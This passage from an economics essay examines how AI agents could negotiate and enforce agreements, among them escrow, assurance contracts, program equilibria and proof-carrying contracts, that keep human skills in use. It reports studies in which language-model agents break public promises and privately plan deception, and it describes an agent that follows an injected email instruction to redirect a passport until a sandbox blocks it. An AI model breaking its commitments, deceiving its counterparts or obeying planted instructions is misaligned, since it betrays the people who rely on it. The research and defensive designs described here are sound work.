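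Krier guesses, without measurements, that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies tomorrow. There is more evidence that agents can negotiate at all, some of it from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA is spending nearly £50 million on its Scaling Trust programme, whose statement of aims cites Krier as well as Shahidi and colleagues.

ARIA says AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. It argues that agents need to know what their principals want, be capable enough for the task, and deal safely with other agents that may try to cheat them. It leaves the first two to the AI industry and funds work on the third, mostly through cryptography and secure hardware. One aim is to let agents make contracts without a trusted go-between. Another is to let someone share sensitive data and then get proof that the recipient has deleted it, which could help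 firms that are reluctant to show competitors their staffing plans. ARIA says a public testing ground is due to open in early 2027. Agents there will have to complete tasks together without leaking their principals' secrets.

In one of the programme's early projects, two agents that did not trust each other negotiated a contract and then wrote it as a program that enforced the terms automatically. Marro says in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that this shows negotiation between agents is now "surprisingly feasible". The team's next step is to do the same with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents.

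### Costs that agents add

Making transactions easier can also create new problems. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, applicants send far more of them, and employers have to spend more time sorting through them. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion. It is also an externality, since each applicant gains a little by applying but makes everyone else's application harder to notice. One reader commented on Krier's essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, that the effort of overcoming a transaction cost can be useful because it shows that a person really wants the thing.

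Companies that profit from confused customers may respond to better agents by making their prices harder to compare. The internet also made prices easy to compare, but it largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, which many economists had expected it to do.

Agents also make it easier to fake an identity. Someone could pose as a thousand residents and claim compensation for each, which would ruin a system of instant coalitions. Shahidi and colleagues discuss ways for people to prove they are unique humans, including iris scans, but these work well only if nearly everyone uses them. An agent provided by a shopping platform may also steer its user towards whatever the platform wants to sell.

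Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by putting some costs back, for example by charging for each post. Transaction costs may therefore settle well above zero. They leave open whether people will be better off overall, and note that adopting agents can be sensible for each person and still leave everyone with a poor result, which is also how a collective deskilling trap works.

Fake identities are hardly a danger among the 100 firms, because they all know each other, and 100 proposals would not overwhelm anyone. Obfuscation is more of a worry, because a firm could run a training programme that looks good in the records but teaches very little.

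### A deal for the 100 firms

The deal below applies ideas from Krier, Shahidi and colleagues, and ARIA to the 100 firms, with invented numbers. None of them proposes this deal or focuses mainly on human skills. When each firm's agent considered only its own firm's choice, it correctly advised closing the training programme. Now suppose the agents can also negotiate with each other.

The agents first find the firms that hire from the same pool of staff, using job advertisements and career histories. A training programme costs 10 and is worth only 0.3 to each firm, so an agreement between only two firms would leave both worse off. If 33 firms all trained, each would net −0.1, and if 34 did, each would net 0.2. An agreement therefore needs at least 34 members, far more than the two agents in Marro's project.

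Each agent then works out what trained staff are worth to its own firm, based on what the firm spends on vacancies, mistakes and breakdowns. Suppose one programme turns out to be worth 0.55 a year to each of 50 firms that depend heavily on experienced people, and 0.05 to each of the other 50. The total is still 30. The agents could pool these figures in an encrypted calculation that reveals the totals but not any single firm's plans. However, nothing so far gives a firm a reason to report its figure honestly.

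If all 100 firms trained, the high-value firms would net 45 each, but the low-value firms would lose 5 each and refuse to sign. The agents therefore add an annual payment from each high-value firm to a low-value one. Any amount between 5 and 45 would leave both better off than if nobody trained. Suppose they agree on 10, which covers the full cost of a programme. The agents also have to define what counts as training, for example how many juniors a firm must take on and how many hours those juniors must work without AI.

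The agents present the draft to their managers, and it takes effect once all 100 have signed. Each high-value firm puts 20 into escrow at the start of the year. Half goes to a low-value firm when that firm completes its training, and the high-value firm gets the other half back when it completes its own. A firm that breaks its promise does not receive its half.

| What one firm nets in a year | High-value firm | Low-value firm |
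|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains | 0 | 0 |
| All train, with no payments | 45 | −5 |
| All train under the contract | 35 | 5 |
| It signs but does not train, and the others do | 34.45 | 4.95 |

Once the money is in escrow, both kinds of firm earn slightly more by keeping the promise than by breaking it. The agents monitor the deal by checking rotas and training records and arranging for juniors to take occasional tests without AI. Because the gain is so small, the deal depends on those checks being accurate, and it is harder to check that people have practised than that a delivery has arrived. The escrow also affects only firms that have signed, so it gives a firm no reason to sign if it expects the others to go ahead anyway.

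The example also shows the role of starting rights in the Coase theorem. Suppose the law required every firm to train unless all the others released it. A low-value firm would save 9.95 by closing its programme, but the others would lose 29.95 in total and would want at least that much to release it, so it would keep training. The same programmes would run as under the contract, but the low-value firms would each lose 5 a year instead of gaining 5.

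Agents could also bring in people outside the industry. On their own, the firms would close a programme that costs 10 and is worth only 5 to them together, even if it is worth 8 to patients or customers. But if the outsiders' agents offered more than 5 in total towards the cost, the firms would do better to keep it open, and the outsiders would still gain as long as they paid less than 8. If a million people split that payment, each share would be far too small for anyone to negotiate in person, so Krier's instant coalitions would make the most difference here, if people chose to contribute. But some of the 8 may go to people not yet born, who have no agents to bargain for them.

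## Could an assurance contract get a group out?

The contract the agents drew up for the 100 firms needed side payments, money in escrow and a signature from every firm. An assurance contract is simpler. It is a pledge that binds its signers only if a stated number of people sign. Most crowdfunding sites work this way, returning backers' money when a project misses its target. The pledge removes the risk of acting alone, which is sometimes a group's only obstacle.

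### A streetlight and a dike

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a street whose residents want a streetlight. Each resident offers as much money as they like. If the offers cover the cost, a collector buys the light. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. Suppose the light costs 1 and two residents value it at 0.6 each. If both offer 0.5, neither can do better by changing their own offer, since offering less would lose the light and offering more would waste money. But the same is true if both offer nothing, because buying the light alone would mean paying 1 for something worth 0.6.

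Bagnoli and Lipman think the second outcome is fragile. Neither resident would sensibly offer more than 0.6, so each knows that an offer below 0.4 cannot get the light built. A slightly higher offer might, and it costs nothing if it fails. They prove that residents who reason this way get the light whenever it is worth more than it costs. The proof assumes that each resident knows what the light is worth to the others.

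It also assumes that the choice is all or nothing. Suppose the street could have two lights, costing 1 and 1.3, and each of the two residents values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. Both lights are worth buying, but at least one resident would have to give 1.15 or more of the 2.3 needed. That resident could give 1 less and lose only the second light, which they value at 0.7. A single round of offers works only if a small withdrawal causes a large loss. With training programmes the loss is small, because 99 of them are worth nearly as much as 100, so a pledge among firms has to create a large loss by cancelling everything if too few sign.

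Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons for not contributing. Both apply in a town that can stop a flood only by building a dike six feet high. The first is that someone who works while the others stay home wastes effort worth 100. The second is that when everyone else works, a person gains 900 by joining them but 950 by staying home. Someone who stays home for the second reason is a free-rider, a party that stays out of an agreement and enjoys what the members provide.

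If the mayor announces that work will start only when enough people have turned up, nobody risks wasting their effort, but the free-rider still gets 950 instead of 900. If work requires everyone to turn up, free-riding becomes impossible, but the dike still may not get built, because anyone who expects a neighbour to stay at home has no reason to go.

### Thresholds for the 100 firms

If a training programme costs a firm 10 a year and is worth 0.3 to every firm, a pledge to train leaves its signers better off only if at least 34 firms sign. Suppose the pledge takes effect at that number and exactly 34 sign. Each signer nets only 0.2 but has no reason to withdraw, because withdrawing would cancel the pledge and leave it with nothing. The other 66 firms net 10.2 each and don't want to join, since a thirty-fifth signer would net only 0.5. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain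 by changing its own choice alone. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to sign, because one signature would make no difference.

| Signers needed | Each signer nets | Each firm outside nets | All 100 firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 680 |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 75 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 20 | (none outside) | 2,000 |

A threshold of 34 leaves almost no room for error. If a programme turned out to be worth 0.29 instead of 0.3, the 34 signers would lose 0.14 each. With a threshold of 50, the programme's value could fall to 0.2 before signers lost anything. But at any threshold below 100, a firm outside the pledge is 10 better off than one inside it, so every firm would prefer the pledge to succeed without its signature.

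### A bonus for signing a pledge that fails

Tabarrok's solution, which he calls a dominant assurance contract, is to pay the signers if the pledge fails. Suppose an organiser offers the firms a pledge that needs all 100 signatures, and promises to pay each signer 1 if it falls short.

| What one firm nets | The other 99 all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It signs | 20 | 1 |
| It refuses | 0 | 0 |

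Signing is now a dominant strategy. A firm that expects the pledge to fail signs to collect the bonus, and one that expects it to succeed signs to get the training, so all 100 sign and the organiser pays nothing. Any bonus above zero would have the same effect. The organiser could also charge each firm 1 if the pledge succeeds. It would then take in 100 on success and pay out at most 99 on failure.

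The zeros in the bottom row depend on the pledge lapsing when one firm refuses. If a firm believed the other 99 would go ahead without it, refusing would bring it 29.7 instead of 20. The other 99 would have an obvious reason to go ahead, because they all want training.

A bonus does less when the threshold is below 100. It still rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, because a lone signer would collect the bonus. But signing is no longer the best choice regardless of what the others do. With a threshold of 34, for example, a firm that expects 34 others to sign does better by staying out. Suppose the firms can't settle which of them will sign, and each signs with the same probability, set so that signing and staying out pay equally well on average. At that threshold, the pledge practically never succeeds without a bonus. It succeeds about one time in ten with a bonus of 1 and about half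 the time with a bonus of 10, though with the larger bonus each failure would cost the organiser about 300.

In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents the idea as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson concluded in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could supply the right amount of goods that everyone shares, because people gain by understating what such goods are worth to them.

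Private values do weaken the contract considerably. In the version of Tabarrok's model where the organiser doesn't know what the good is worth to each person, the organiser can expect to raise

*V*\* × *K* × (the probability that exactly *K* people sign),

where *K* is the threshold and *V*\* is the lowest value at which a person signs. The probability is there because people pay for a shared good only in so far as their own signature might be decisive. Suppose 100 people value a good at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, or about 50 in total. The organiser does best by requiring about half of them to sign, and can expect to raise about 2. With 10,000 people the good is worth 5,000, but the expected sum is only about 20, because it grows with the square root of the number of people.

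A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, concludes that these contracts can't raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some floor. An organiser who knew that each of the 100 people valued it at 0.4 or more could require everyone to sign and charge each person just under 0.4, which would raise nearly 40 instead of 2.

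### Experiments with refunds and bonuses

A promise of refunds can raise contributions even without a bonus. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) asked 3,000 households to donate to a university campaign. Households gave more when they were promised a refund if the campaign missed its goal. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) found that refunds had only a small effect in a laboratory game where contributions did some good below the threshold and more above it. Almost every group reached the threshold. Training resembles that game in one respect, because a firm's programme is useful however many other firms run one.

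The most detailed evidence on bonuses comes from Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. They put 280 Purdue University students into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student had a private value for the project, drawn at random between 20 and 100, and could watch the contributions come in. The projects were worth 600 on average and never less than 469, so all of them were worth funding.

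| | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonuses per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% bonus on all contributions | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% bonus on first-minute contributions | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, although the difference between the two could be chance. They clearly differed in their effect on timing. When any contribution could earn a bonus, people tended to wait. The typical campaign took 110 of its 120 seconds to reach the point where one person could profitably close the gap, which left little time for anyone to do it. When only early contributions earned a bonus, the typical campaign reached that point in 58 seconds.

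The early bonus also paid for itself. If the project cost the fundraiser 273 and the target was 300, it earned 16.4 per campaign with the early bonus, 15.4 with no bonus and 3.1 with a bonus on all contributions. A smaller early bonus of 10% had little effect, with 49% of campaigns succeeding.

In all three conditions, success became less common as the rounds went on, because people increasingly held back until the last few seconds. Firms that had to renew a training pledge every year might learn the same habit. Since every project was worth funding, the experiment didn't test whether bonuses would also get bad projects funded, such as training in a skill AI has made worthless.

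The students could give any amount, while a firm either runs a programme or doesn't. Tabarrok's *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a newer experiment by the same three economists in which people made a yes-or-no choice. Each owned an asset, such as a plot of land, and a project went ahead only if enough owners agreed to sell. Owners who refused could earn more than those who sold, just as firms outside a training pledge do. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for willing sellers had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. A bonus should have roughly the same effect on a pledge that needs 34 of 100 firms, helping a good deal without guaranteeing success.

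### Phones and social media

Some American parents already use a pledge of this kind. Parents who join the Wait Until 8th campaign promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. According to the campaign's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pledge becomes active once ten families from the same grade and school have signed, and signers stay anonymous until then. By October 2025, the campaign had more than 130,000 pledges from all 50 states. A local organiser says in Fox 32 Chicago's *'Wait Until 8th'* that the worry parents mention most is that their child will be left out.

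These figures show that many people will sign such a pledge, but not how many keep it. Parents can spot a broken pledge more easily than firms can, because they notice when a classmate has a new phone. The threshold is also low. With ten families, a child won't be the only one without a phone, but in a grade of 100 the child may still be left out of most group chats. A parent who minds being in a small minority would want a higher threshold.

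In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how much American college students wanted a collective way off TikTok or Instagram. With real money at stake, students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account alone for four weeks, and then how much if other students at their university were also paid to do so. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students, themselves included, to deactivate together. The researchers told them that the joint deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up, so the experiment had the form of an assurance contract.

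According to a summary by the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, the average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit alone and $39 if others were quitting too, but would pay $24 for everybody to quit. That last figure rose to $43 when the average included students who didn't use TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps, and users wanted to keep those, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the answers about TikTok. In a policy brief, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) name the fear of missing out as a key reason why students use platforms they would rather see gone.

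The $39 matters for whether a pledge would last, because the average user would still have wanted that payment to stay off TikTok after the other students had left. In an assurance game, a student whose friends had all left would be glad to leave too. In a 2023 draft with slightly different estimates, Bursztyn and colleagues report that about 70% of TikTok users would still have wanted payment, compared with 93% if they were quitting alone. So most of these students would need something to hold them to a pledge even after everyone else had complied. But the experiment may understate how much TikTok's appeal would fade if everyone left, because friends at other universities and students who hadn't taken part would still have been on it.

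Researchers could ask students or junior staff the same questions about AI. People are in a collective trap if they would need to be paid to give up AI alone but would pay to have their whole class or team give it up. If they would be willing to keep working without AI as long as the others did, a single joint pledge could get them out.

### What agents could add

Wait Until 8th groups families by school and grade, which is easy because parents know both. The right group for a pledge about skills is harder to find. It might be a few surgeons at different hospitals who could realistically practise together. Agents could find these surgeons from their work schedules and propose a pledge to them, even if they have never met.

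Agents could also set better thresholds. If a programme is again worth 0.55 to each of 50 firms and 0.05 to each of the rest, the low-value firms would refuse to sign a pledge that needed all 100. Agents that knew these values could offer the pledge only to the 50 high-value firms and require all 50 to sign. Each signer would net 17.5, and with a failure bonus signing would again be the dominant strategy. The 100 firms together would gain 1,000 a year, half as much as under the contract with side payments, but nobody would have to negotiate a payment.

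The LessWrong post suggests that artificial general intelligence might make dominant assurance contracts more useful by better predicting what people value. This is probably the largest contribution AI could make to these contracts, because the sum in the example above shrinks from 40 to 2 when the organiser doesn't know what people value. But people have a reason to hide how much they care if they expect the organiser's agent to charge them whatever it thinks they would pay.

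Agents would also let people make private offers with different conditions. Suppose 100 doctors are considering reading some scans each week without AI to stay in practice. Twenty would join a group of at least 20, another 30 would join a group of at least 50, and another 25 would join a group of at least 80. The other 25 won't join on any terms. In an open meeting, everyone might wait for somebody else to volunteer. The agents can start with the 75 willing doctors and remove anyone whose condition isn't met. This removes the 25 who require a group of 80 and leaves 50, which is enough for everyone who remains. The agents then announce the group of 50 without anyone having to volunteer first.

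Doctors who want to practise with others have no reason to lie about their conditions for joining. But if practising is a burden that mostly benefits others, a doctor could falsely claim to need 80 participants, drop out of the group and still benefit from colleagues who kept up their skills.

A person has time to consider only a few pledges, while an agent could consider hundreds. Cason and colleagues always ran two campaigns side by side, and the features of one usually made no clear difference to the other, but they did not test more than two at once. With hundreds on offer, an agent would need a way to recognise serious ones, and a failure bonus could help. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) point out in *Signaling Quality* that an organiser with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus and so is more willing to offer one.

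Bonuses would also attract agents looking for pledges that are bound to fail. If one of the 100 firms had publicly ruled out training, the other 99 could sign and collect a bonus of 1 each without intending to train. Organisers would therefore need to forecast accurately whether a pledge will succeed before offering a bonus, and to stop signers from profiting by sabotaging it.

### Keeping a pledge after it takes effect

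An assurance contract works best for a group in an assurance game. Suppose the firms' shared college needs 60 of them to stay open, and that sending juniors costs a firm 10 and brings it 12 while the college is open. A firm loses nothing by signing a pledge that binds only if 60 firms sign. If the pledge succeeds, each signer nets 2, while firms outside it net nothing and so have a reason to join. Tabarrok shows that when only signers can use what the pledge provides, a failure bonus makes signing the dominant strategy at any threshold. The same holds for a group that needs practice partners to relearn a skill.

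Once the college is open, a single successful pledge can last for years without penalties, as long as each firm expects enough others to continue.

In the original example, where each firm trains its own juniors and all 100 benefit, the pledge changes a firm's incentives only while the firm is deciding whether to sign, when its refusal can cancel the whole deal. Once the pledge is in force and the other firms have started training, a signer that quietly closes its programme gains 9.7 a year, the same as it would without a pledge. A failure bonus can't prevent this, because the pledge has already succeeded. To keep the firms training, breaking the pledge would have to cost a firm more than 9.7 a year for as long as the training is meant to continue.

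## Can agents make promises about human practice binding?

A promise to keep a training programme open does not change what a firm gains by closing it. Even if all 100 firms announce that they will train, each still earns 9.7 more a year by breaking its word, whether or not it trusts the others.

Economists call announcements like these cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cheap talk can still be informative when the parties' interests are close enough. If the firms share a college that stays open only while most of them use it, a firm that says it will send its juniors has a reason to do so, and the others can believe it. But if each firm runs its own programme, even a firm that means to cheat wants the others to train. Honest and dishonest firms therefore make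 the same announcement, and nobody learns anything from it.

AI agents readily break unenforced promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine language models a public promise in each of six games, then let them act in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models' written reasoning usually showed no awareness of the breach. Some of these breaches harmed nobody. The researchers also wrote the promises, so the figure may not apply to promises agents make themselves.

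In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three models make their own announcements over ten rounds. They found that breaches were mostly planned. In the conditions with the most deception, the model's private plan already included the breach more than 90% of the time. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, which opened a gap in earnings in the first round that lasted through all ten.

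### Ways to bind an agent

A commitment device is something a party sets up to prevent or penalize its own later defection. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that agents will need such devices, either new ones or connections to those people already use. In one proposed use, which closely resembles a way out of the deskilling trap, each agent would agree to give up a risky activity that benefits its user if the other agents do too.

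A legal contract penalises a firm after it defects. If a court would order a firm that closes its programme to pay 15 a year, closing would cost the firm 5.3 a year instead of earning it 9.7. The firm, not its agent, would owe the money, because the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who can be held liable for a breach. But lawsuits are slow, and the other firms have to find out about the breach before they can sue.

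Escrow avoids most of the delay because a third party already holds the money. A smart contract replaces that third party with a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter. One agent publishes the program, and the other can read exactly what it will do before any money moves. This works well when the contract depends only on facts recorded on the ledger. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about a building's condition, which a smart contract cannot enforce without a reliable digital source of information about the building. An agreement about training would likewise need a reliable digital source of information about the training.

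Chan and colleagues describe other limits. An agent that has misunderstood its user may commit the user's money to a project the user does not want. Agents that cooperate better with each other may do so at the expense of outsiders. And if a commitment device works by altering the agent, the user can escape the commitment by shutting the agent down. A hospital could set its AI never to read practice scans for trainees, but the trainees could still open a different AI on their phones.

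### Programs that read one another

Another kind of commitment needs no court or deposit. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose an industry has two firms, a training scheme costs 10, and each scheme is worth 6 to each firm.

| Net for firm A, firm B | B trains | B stops |
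|---|---|---|
| A trains | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| A stops | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

Stopping is the dominant strategy, as it is for the 100 firms. Suppose each firm submits a program that trains if the other firm's program is an exact copy, and stops otherwise. Both firms then train and net 2 each. If firm A replaces its program with any other, firm B's program stops, and A nets 0 at best. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own program, which is the definition of a program equilibrium.

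The two programs have to match exactly, so even an extra space in one of them ends the cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a sturdier program. It cooperates with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. If the fixed probability is 5%, two such programs always train. Against a program that never trains, the sturdier one trains only 5% of the time, so the expected payoff for the firm that never trains is 0.3 instead of 2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies the wider family of programs that run their opponents' code. These programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act the same, even if the opponents' code differs.

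Language models can already play such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed several models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. They then had a model write programs under instructions to cooperate, to deceive, or only to maximise its own score, and simulated which kind of agent would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could sustain itself. In a more complicated game, the score-maximising agents displaced both.

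In these experiments, two players could see all of each other's code, and in every game the program's output was the action. A firm's agent could truthfully publish code that books juniors into training sessions whenever the other firms' agents do the same. That code controls the bookings, but the juniors still have to turn up and practise.

### Experiments with enforcement

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of ways to sustain cooperation between AI agents. Six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then added one of several mechanisms. With repetition, the same players met again and remembered what had happened. With reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw a record of that partner's past behaviour. Players could also let a mediator decide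 for them, following a published plan that depended on which other players had delegated, or sign a contract that adjusted players' points according to their actions. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

In the table, 0% means that the players earned as much as if all had defected, and 100% as much as if all had cooperated. The last column shows a simulation in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned most.

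| Mechanism | Share of the gain from cooperation | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | (not simulated) |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the newer models defected almost every time. With contracts or mediators, models told to act selfishly mostly cooperated, and competition between models increased cooperation. So the worry that market pressure will produce uncooperative agents seems to apply mainly where nothing enforces agreements. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that rational players could sustain full cooperation under every type of mechanism, though one version of the reputation mechanism needs detailed records, and universal defection remains an equilibrium.

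Repetition worked surprisingly well for a mechanism with no enforcer, and the 100 firms also deal with each other every year. Suppose they all threaten to stop training permanently if anyone cheats, and that a firm values income 10% less for each year it has to wait. Training forever is then worth 200 to the firm, while cheating for ten years before anyone notices is worth about 193, so the threat could deter even cheating that stays hidden that long.

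The other firms would not want to carry out this penalty. If one firm stopped training, the remaining 99 would still net 19.7 each by continuing to train, so they would have a strong reason to forgive it, and a firm that expects forgiveness will cheat. A mistaken accusation could also close every training programme in the industry. A penalty that falls only on the cheat avoids both problems.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of a contract matters. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying one chip of the matching colour for each square. One player started with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so on many boards they needed each other's help. Only players who reached the goal scored, earning 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. Players could promise to pay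 for each other's later moves and then break the promise.

Without a contract, the six models broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model. The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game began. In one version, a judge model turned the deal into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player who did not have the chips they owed scored zero. In another, the deal stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covered the move.

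Coded contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded one and only 46% with a plain-language one, so a vague contract can be worse than none. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few, so the players still had to make further trades. Players with plain-language contracts proposed only 1.4 of these a game, compared with 3.0 for those with coded contracts, and when they turned a trade down, they more often said that the contract already provided what they needed.

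When one player could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's, so the stronger player has little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board, always against a copy of the same model. Stronger models might draft better plain-language contracts, which matters for training juniors because a term like "the junior must work through the case unaided" is hard to write as code.

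### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a system that stops an agent from breaching a contract, whereas an enforcer that acts after a breach cannot undo it. The parties write the terms in a formal language, and the agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, such as a payment service, it must first supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the action does not go ahead and the agent receives an error message.

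In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The model then rates the hotel 5, and a repeat request returns the same recorded rating. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The agency receives its €300 fee from escrow only after the agent has proved that the bookings and the visa are in place.

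In simplified form, the agent has to prove that

for every *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*), and every *s*′ with D(*s*, *s*′), C(*s*′) holds.

Here *v* is what the agent can see, *s* is any situation consistent with that, and C means that the situation satisfies the contract. D links each situation to every situation the action could bring about, including those that arise while it is under way. If the agent has committed €900 and asks for a booking that could cost up to €260, the worst case is €1,160, and a proof is easy. If the booking could cost up to €1,200, the worst case is €2,100, and no proof exists, even if the actual price would probably have been lower.

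Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms then hold at every moment from its start to its close, even if the agent is hostile. They assume nothing about the agent, but they make four assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do, and any outside changes in the meantime.
- The Airlock starts the contract only when its terms hold, and keeps them satisfied between the agent's actions.
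- The Airlock runs as designed.

The theorem protects people in practice only if the Airlock's records are also accurate and the contract's terms match what the parties meant. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or what resources this takes, and their construction covers one agent under one contract.

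Suppose the Airlock held the 100 firms' deposits and returned each one only on proof that the firm's juniors had completed 400 hours of unaided work. No firm's agent could collect the deposit early or send the money elsewhere. But the proof would depend on a record of those hours, and a firm that falsified the record before it reached the Airlock would get its deposit back.

### Checking what people do

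In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine radiologists who gradually come to confirm whatever the AI suggests, while the AI learns from their confirmations. The department's logs would accurately show qualified doctors reading thousands of scans. A contract to preserve skill needs a way to distinguish these doctors from those who still make their own judgements.

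Firms could write at least three kinds of check into such a contract.

| What the contract requires | What a pass shows | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI service refuses to help during practice | That service gave no help | Use a second service, or a model on a private laptop |
| Staff log their hours of practice | Somebody was logged in | Approve cases without studying them |
| Staff take regular tests without AI | What they could do that day | Coach them for the test, or hire people trained elsewhere |

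A service that withholds help is easy to set up and suits people who want to learn but give in to temptation, like the chess students who kept requesting tips they knew were bad for them. Opening a second service takes some effort, which may be enough to stop them. It won't stop a firm that wants the work done quickly. If all the big AI companies joined the scheme, people would lose the easiest ways around it, but anyone could still download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer.

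Logged hours are weaker evidence. The firm saves money by exaggerating them, and a tired junior may willingly go along. An AI agent could look for suspicious patterns, such as a junior reading difficult scans as fast as easy ones or making the same errors as a particular AI model. But a firm that knows which patterns the agent looks for can avoid them.

Supervised tests are the best of the three because they measure the skill itself, and juniors can't turn to a second AI service in a room without devices. Even a quiz as short as Shen and Tamkin's can reveal a difference in skill. But for the 100 firms, a good result does not show who did the training. A firm could close its programme, hire people its competitors had trained and still pass. The contract would have to require tests when juniors join and again later, and credit the firm only with the improvement. Drawing names at random on the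 morning of the test would stop a firm from coaching only the juniors it expects to be tested.

No test is perfect, so the size of the deposit matters. Suppose a firm loses a deposit *D* if it fails the year's checks, that a cheating firm fails with probability *p* and an honest one with probability *q*. Honesty pays if

*D* × (*p* − *q*) > 9.7.

The table gives the approximate deposit at which honesty begins to pay, and assumes that forfeited deposits leave the industry.

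| Cheating firms that fail | Honest firms that fail | Deposit needed | An honest firm's average net per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10.3 | 19.9 |
| 60% | 10% | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| 60% | 40% | 48.5 | 0.6 |

Checks that miss 40% of cheats are good enough, as long as they rarely fail honest firms. If they often fail honest firms, the deposit has to be so large that the agreement is hardly worth having.

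Juniors could also help with enforcement, because a junior whose firm only pretends to train her misses out on skills she could use elsewhere. If she had her own AI representative, it could report the firm without naming her. But other juniors may prefer an easier day without the training, and constant monitoring could turn all of them against the scheme. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement works only while the people in it accept it, and that people who see it as illegitimate resist it, get around it or leave. The firms' agents should therefore consult the juniors before agreeing to monitor them.

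How much checking a group needs depends on its game. If surgeons are happy to practise as long as the others do, they have little reason to fake their practice, so the checks above are mainly for groups like the 100 firms.

### When competitors agree to use less AI

Even a contract that agents could enforce perfectly might be illegal. The 100 firms compete for staff and perhaps for customers. If they agree that juniors must do part of the work without AI, they all give up a cheaper way of working, and each can raise its prices knowing that the others' costs have risen too. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. European Union law has a similar ban, with an exception for some agreements that improve production and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

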